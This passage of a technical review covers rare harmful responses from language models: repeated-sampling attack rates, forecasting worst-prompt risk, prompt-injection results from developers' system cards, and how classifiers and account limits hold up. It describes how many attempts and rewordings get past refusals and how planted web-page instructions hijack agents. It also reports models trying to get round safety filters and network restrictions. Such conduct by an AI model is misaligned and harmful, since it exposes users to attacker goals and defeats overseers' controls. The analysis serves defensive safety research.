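| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | The worst prompts | Lower accuracy on some tasks, and about twice the time per step | None reported |

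### Training against the worst of N

The most direct approach would be to draw N responses to each prompt during training and minimise ASR@N. No known work from 2026 does this for refusals. The calculus suggests what such training would do. For a single prompt, a small change in the log-odds of harm changes ASR@N in proportion to Np(1 − p)^N, which gives the following weights:

| p | Weight when minimising ASR@1 | Weight when minimising ASR@1,000 |
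|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Training on ASR@1 mostly affects the prompts that fail most often. Training on ASR@1,000 mostly affects prompts with p near 1/1,000 and would do almost nothing for a prompt that produces harm half the time, because a small improvement would still leave harm almost certain within 1,000 tries. A developer would need to combine the two. RePULSe in effect does this, since its first term is ordinary reinforcement learning and its second gives every prompt the same total weight, however small p is.

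Several recent methods use part of this idea. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes training that places a harmful passage at several random positions, picks the position where the model does worst, and trains the model to return to refusing from there. This targets the worst of k positions in a text rather than the worst of k sampled responses. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) offers a general algorithm for objectives that, like CVaR, are not simple averages over responses. ASR@N is another such objective, so the algorithm might apply to it.

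*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) trains models with CVaR and a related risk measure on a set of safety preferences, and tests whether this lowers average performance. It compares the trained models by how often one model's response is preferred to, or safer than, another's. This kind of comparison can't reveal a harmful response that appears once in 10,000 samples.

The closest example with a measured curve is RULE, an unlearning method from Reisizadeh and colleagues that trains against sampled leaks. It kept leakage low even with 128 responses. The same approach may work less well for refusals, because a limited number of training samples would miss many of the forms a harmful answer can take.

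### Does ordinary training generalise far enough?

This effort would be unnecessary if training against common harmful responses also removed the rare ones, and it must do so to some extent. Angell and colleagues estimated a harm probability of about 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4. Even if the true probability is a million times higher, reinforcement learning could hardly have made it that low by sampling harmful answers to that request and penalising each one.

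Zhao and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. In the first setting, they added a fixed extra penalty for low rewards to standard reinforcement learning. Penalising all outputs that scored below −3 reduced outputs below −5 more than penalising only those below −5. (Their appendix prints these thresholds without the minus signs.) They suspect that the model generalised from the more common, moderately bad outputs to the worst ones. RePULSe also relies on generalisation, because they tested it on prompts that were not used in training.

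But generalisation is uneven. In tests by Angell and colleagues, an ordinary paraphrase could raise p many thousandfold. Most of the bad outputs in the two-token experiment were swear words, which should have made it an easy case, but the standard methods still levelled off. In Coalson and Hong's tests, the original Llama2-7B rarely gave harmful responses to plain requests, but it did so for nearly every request after thousands of rewordings.

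Coalson and Hong's results also suggest that a developer does not need to find rare harmful responses by sampling. They tested five kinds of extra training that put the model directly into states it would rarely reach by itself, and all five lowered the many-sample rate considerably. This approach also avoids the sampling limit, and it does not need a second model that learns what harmful answers look like.

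Ordinary training seems not to be enough in every case, but it is unclear whether RePULSe is worth the computation it requires. To find out, researchers would have to start from a model that already refuses well, train it with each method using the same amount of computation, and compare ASR@N on new prompts. Ordinary training might do better if it still had much to improve, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' tests with weak KL penalties.

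## Forecasts and developers' reports for deployed systems

A deployed model answers far more prompts than any test contains. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, a billion queries a day produce about a thousand harmful responses. This calculation uses only the average probability of harm, so a developer can't use it to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be. A malicious user who finds a prompt with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer can get one in about ten tries on average and pass the prompt on to others.

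No test can include every prompt that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast the worst prompt in deployment from a much smaller test.

### Extending a line from test to deployment

A test with one response per prompt records only whether each response was harmful. Two prompts that both drew refusals look the same, even if one has a p of 0.01 and the other a p of 10^-12. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate p itself for every test prompt and study how the highest values grow as the list gets longer. They convert each p into a score that measures how near the prompt comes to causing a failure:

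ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

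ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In terms of p, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds at every further step:

| Share of prompts | p exceeded by that share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
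| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the test would almost certainly find no harmful answers. But among a million such prompts, the developer should expect one for which someone misusing the model has an even chance of getting a harmful answer within about ten tries.

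In this forecast, n counts different prompts, whereas N in ASR@N counts attempts at one request. The two are closely related. If a model answers each of n prompts once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When the prompts are random rewordings of one request, this is the chance that a user who rewords the request n times gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance and found that it can be high even when no single prompt has a high p.

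### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers measured how four models responded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments, "harm" meant one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a tester can compute the probability of a given sentence without sampling.

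When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold.

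Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they reassure a developer who should be worried. The straight line through the top ten scores gave a forecast that was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. (This bell curve describes ψ, whereas in Biroli's log-normal law log p follows a bell curve.) The simpler method relies on typical prompts to predict extreme ones. It did especially badly at forecasting how many prompts would have a p above a high threshold, where it was wrong by a factor of thousands on average, compared with a factor of six or seven for the straight line.

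A single fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 sampled responses to each. They counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right in 75% of cases about whether it would exceed 0.5. But with 100 responses per query, the smallest observable p is 0.01, so this check covers a much narrower range than the fixed-sentence tests.

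The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They then gave the same model these prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, a bid for more power. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

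None of these tests approached the size of a real deployment. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. For each substance, one model also wrote all the test and "deployment" queries from one instruction, so they were probably much more alike than real users' messages.

### When the riskiest prompts are of another kind

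In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real messages. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

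These results may not carry over to dangerous instructions, which are much more serious than an offensive first word. But the consistency of the results is striking, because Jones and colleagues' forecasts had erred more often in the safe direction. Schwarzer and Niekum explain the difference by splitting the error into parts.

One part of the forecast's error is noise from ranking the test prompts. This noise has the same form for every model and, with ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, pushes the forecast up on average. A second part comes from curvature: the forecast is too low if the true scores bend above the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they bend below it.

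The last part arises when deployment includes a kind of prompt that the test missed, and it always lowers the forecast. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

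Safety training doesn't necessarily correct a forecast that is too low, even if it makes every prompt safer. If training lowers all the scores by the same amount, the forecast line and the true worst score both fall by that amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If training multiplies every score by the same factor, the gap is rescaled, but the tail keeps its shape and the forecast is still too low.

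A uniform cut in p has nearly the same result. In the table above, the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is about 0.002. Suppose the test missed a rare kind of prompt that raises the true value to 0.1. The forecast is then 46 times too low. If training cuts every p tenfold, the true value falls to 0.01 and the forecast to about 0.0003, so the forecast is still 37 times too low. A developer who relies on it is almost as badly misled as before, even though the model is ten times safer on every prompt.

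### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that the line fits. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small group representing the test and a large group representing deployment. They draw the line through the highest scores in the small group, measure how far the highest scores in the large group lie from it, and adjust the model to reduce the squared distances. A penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

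This can go wrong because a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if the worst prompts get safer, but also if the test prompts get more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest harm probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a score.

They tested it in two artificial settings. In the password game, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. In the gridworld, a small program had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and a few rare layouts contained many of them. The table gives the factor by which each kind of training reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks:

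| Setting | Training for the forecast | Training only to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60 | below 6 |
| Gridworld | 14 | 15 |
| Gridworld, forecast also corrected afterwards | 52 | 26 |

These are squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the error itself shrank about eightfold, and a factor of 14 means it shrank a little under fourfold. In the gridworld, training only to lower risk did as well until the researchers added a simple correction to both forecasts.

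In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. That is far more than any safety training of a real chat model has been shown to achieve, and the task was unusually narrow. The score also covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a 4-billion-parameter model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and neither trained version leaked it in any.

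The gains on real messages were smaller. In early runs on the toxic prompts, both kinds of training ruined the model's replies. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the error fell by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of new prompts.

The method needs a set of prompts as large as the deployment it simulates, at least during training. It can't prepare a model for kinds of attack missing from that set. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, so how well the method would work on the largest existing models is also unknown.

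### Forecasts for new wordings

One weakness of the original forecast is that it estimates the probability of only one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling estimates the probability of any response that the judge labels harmful. They used it to forecast the risk of reworded requests. They took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, 7,725 prompts in total, and randomly assigned 30% to the test and 70% to deployment.

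If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the test prompts have a p above 0.1, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does too. Angell and colleagues report that the test prompts predicted this chance reliably at several thresholds.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment group was only a little over twice as large as the test group, so the forecast required little extrapolation. A random split also puts some paraphrases of almost every request in both groups. The result shows that a tester can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but it provides little evidence about requests on a new subject.

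Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models. Pernice and Aranguri point out in a post on the forum LessWrong that developers usually also have earlier versions with less safety training. By blending a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a less safe variant, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviours, using 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling would need. A developer could do the same before releasing a model and use the results in the forecast.

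### What developers publish about repeated attempts

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Most of the figures for repeated attempts are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions. This differs from answering a harmful request, but it also raises the question of whether lowering the success rate of a single attempt lowers the chance that at least one of many succeeds.

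Anthropic has published more prompt injection results than OpenAI or Google. According to VentureBeat, its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for known attacks, and Google has published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

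Attack success rates can climb steeply with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the rate would have reached 99% after 100 attempts. The lower observed rate means that risk varied greatly between the tests, as it does between harmful prompts.

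Attack success depends on where the model works as well as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, before Anthropic added its safeguards.

### From one generation to the next

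The clearest comparison between generations uses a newer benchmark. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and with the British and American governments' AI security institutes, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the older benchmark, on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The figures for Opus 4.5 therefore can't be compared with these results, which Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes:

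| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The two rates fell by similar factors, about 2.5 for one attempt and 2.75 for 15, as we would expect when the product of p and N is well below one. This is good news for anyone facing a handful of attempts, but 15 attempts are too few to test whether the protection holds over many more.

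The two published figures for Opus 5, for 1 and 15 attempts, barely constrain its rate at 1,000 attempts. They fit a case where attempts can succeed on only about 3% of the tests, with a p of about 0.06 each, which gives a rate of only about 3% at 1,000 attempts. They also fit a case where nearly every test has a p of about 0.0013 and attempts always succeed on a very few, which gives a rate of about 73%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. A figure for 100 attempts, like the one for Opus 4.5, would do much to distinguish these cases.

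Not every new generation improved much. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These figures come from a competitor's card and a benchmark the competitor helped build, though the involvement of two government institutes is somewhat reassuring.

A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic reports a separate test, apparently of models working in a web browser, in which it switched off its safeguards and let the models reason before acting:

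| Model | Newer benchmark, 15 attempts | Browser test, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the benchmark and best in the browser. Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 on the benchmark but about eight times as vulnerable in the browser. A developer who wants to know a product's many-attempt rate has to measure it in that product.

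The card for Opus 5 uses an automated audit to measure cooperation with misuse by the user, which is closer to answering harmful requests. Another model plays the user in about 3,200 sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios, and a judge scores the behaviour. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. But the audit runs only about two sessions per scenario, so it is close to a single-sample measure, even though each session can include several requests. Anthropic's earlier audit of Opus 4.5 ran three sessions per scenario. Averages over so few sessions can't show what a user could get by trying a thousand times.

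The same card includes some evidence from actual use. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, and found that Opus 5 or earlier versions of it tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases in every million responses, and the figure counts only the cases that the monitoring caught.

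### What surrounds a deployed model

The user of a commercial chatbot samples from a model combined with the provider's safeguards. The provider may run a classifier on every response and withhold those flagged as harmful, limit how many requests an account can send, and review suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of these safeguards.

For Opus 5, Anthropic uses classifiers that hand some requests over to the older Opus 4.8 instead of blocking the response. Its audit found that the combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing damage. When someone samples repeatedly and a request is handed over, the relevant p is the older model's.

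How much a classifier helps against repeated sampling depends on which responses it misses. Suppose every prompt has a p of 0.01 and the classifier catches 99% of harmful responses. If its misses are independent, each response has a 1% chance of being harmful and a further 1% chance of getting through, so the effective p is 0.0001. The misses may instead be perfectly correlated within each prompt, so that the classifier catches every harmful response to 99% of the prompts and none to the remaining 1%. The share of prompts for which a harmful response reaches the user is then:

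| | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | about 100% |
| Independent misses | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Misses on the same prompts | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With one sample, the two classifiers are equally good. With 10,000, the classifier with independent misses lets harm through on most prompts, while the one with correlated misses still protects 99% of them. Correlated misses are therefore better on average over a fixed list of prompts, but they leave the other 1% with no protection, and someone who can reword a harmful request may find a version that falls in that 1%.

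A different kind of correlation raises ASR@N at every N. When a safety-trained model does give a harmful response, it may be an unusual one, such as a partial answer surrounded by warnings, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise. If the classifier catches 99% of ordinary harmful text but only 80% of these responses, the effective p is 0.002 instead of 0.0001, and ASR@100 is 18% instead of 1%. Developers therefore need to test a classifier on the responses that their own model produces when its refusals fail.

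Published results suggest that real safeguards can fall well short of this idealised classifier. In the test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so attackers still succeeded almost three quarters as often. The safeguards appear to have done much better in Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software, compared with the 3.70% Anthropic measured without safeguards. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero in 129 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

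A limit on requests doesn't change any probability in the table, but it makes a high N slow to reach. When p is 0.001, a misuser needs about 700 tries for an even chance of a harmful response, which takes a week at 100 requests a day. If safety training lowers p to 0.0001, it takes about ten weeks. An automated script could make up for that tenfold cut in minutes on an open-weight model, but on a limited account the cut adds about nine weeks, unless the misuser opens more accounts.

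Account review can do what neither training nor a classifier does alone, which is to put a ceiling on the rate for every prompt. Return to the classifier that independently catches 99% of harmful responses, and suppose that the provider closes an account at the tenth catch. The misuser succeeds only if the classifier misses at least one harmful response before it has caught ten. The chance of that is

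1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

This holds regardless of the model's p or how many requests the account could have sent. A lower p only delays the outcome. Someone with ten accounts has a 63% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

False alarms limit how strict a provider can be. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests gets ten flags on average and is likely to lose their account. The provider can raise the threshold for heavy users or have people check the flags before closing an account, but both give a misuser more tries.

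These account controls are of little use against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. Someone who plants instructions on a web page gets a new attempt each time another person's model reads it, and the requests all come from innocent users. If 1,000 users' models each read the page once, with a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect two successes even though no account has made more than one request.
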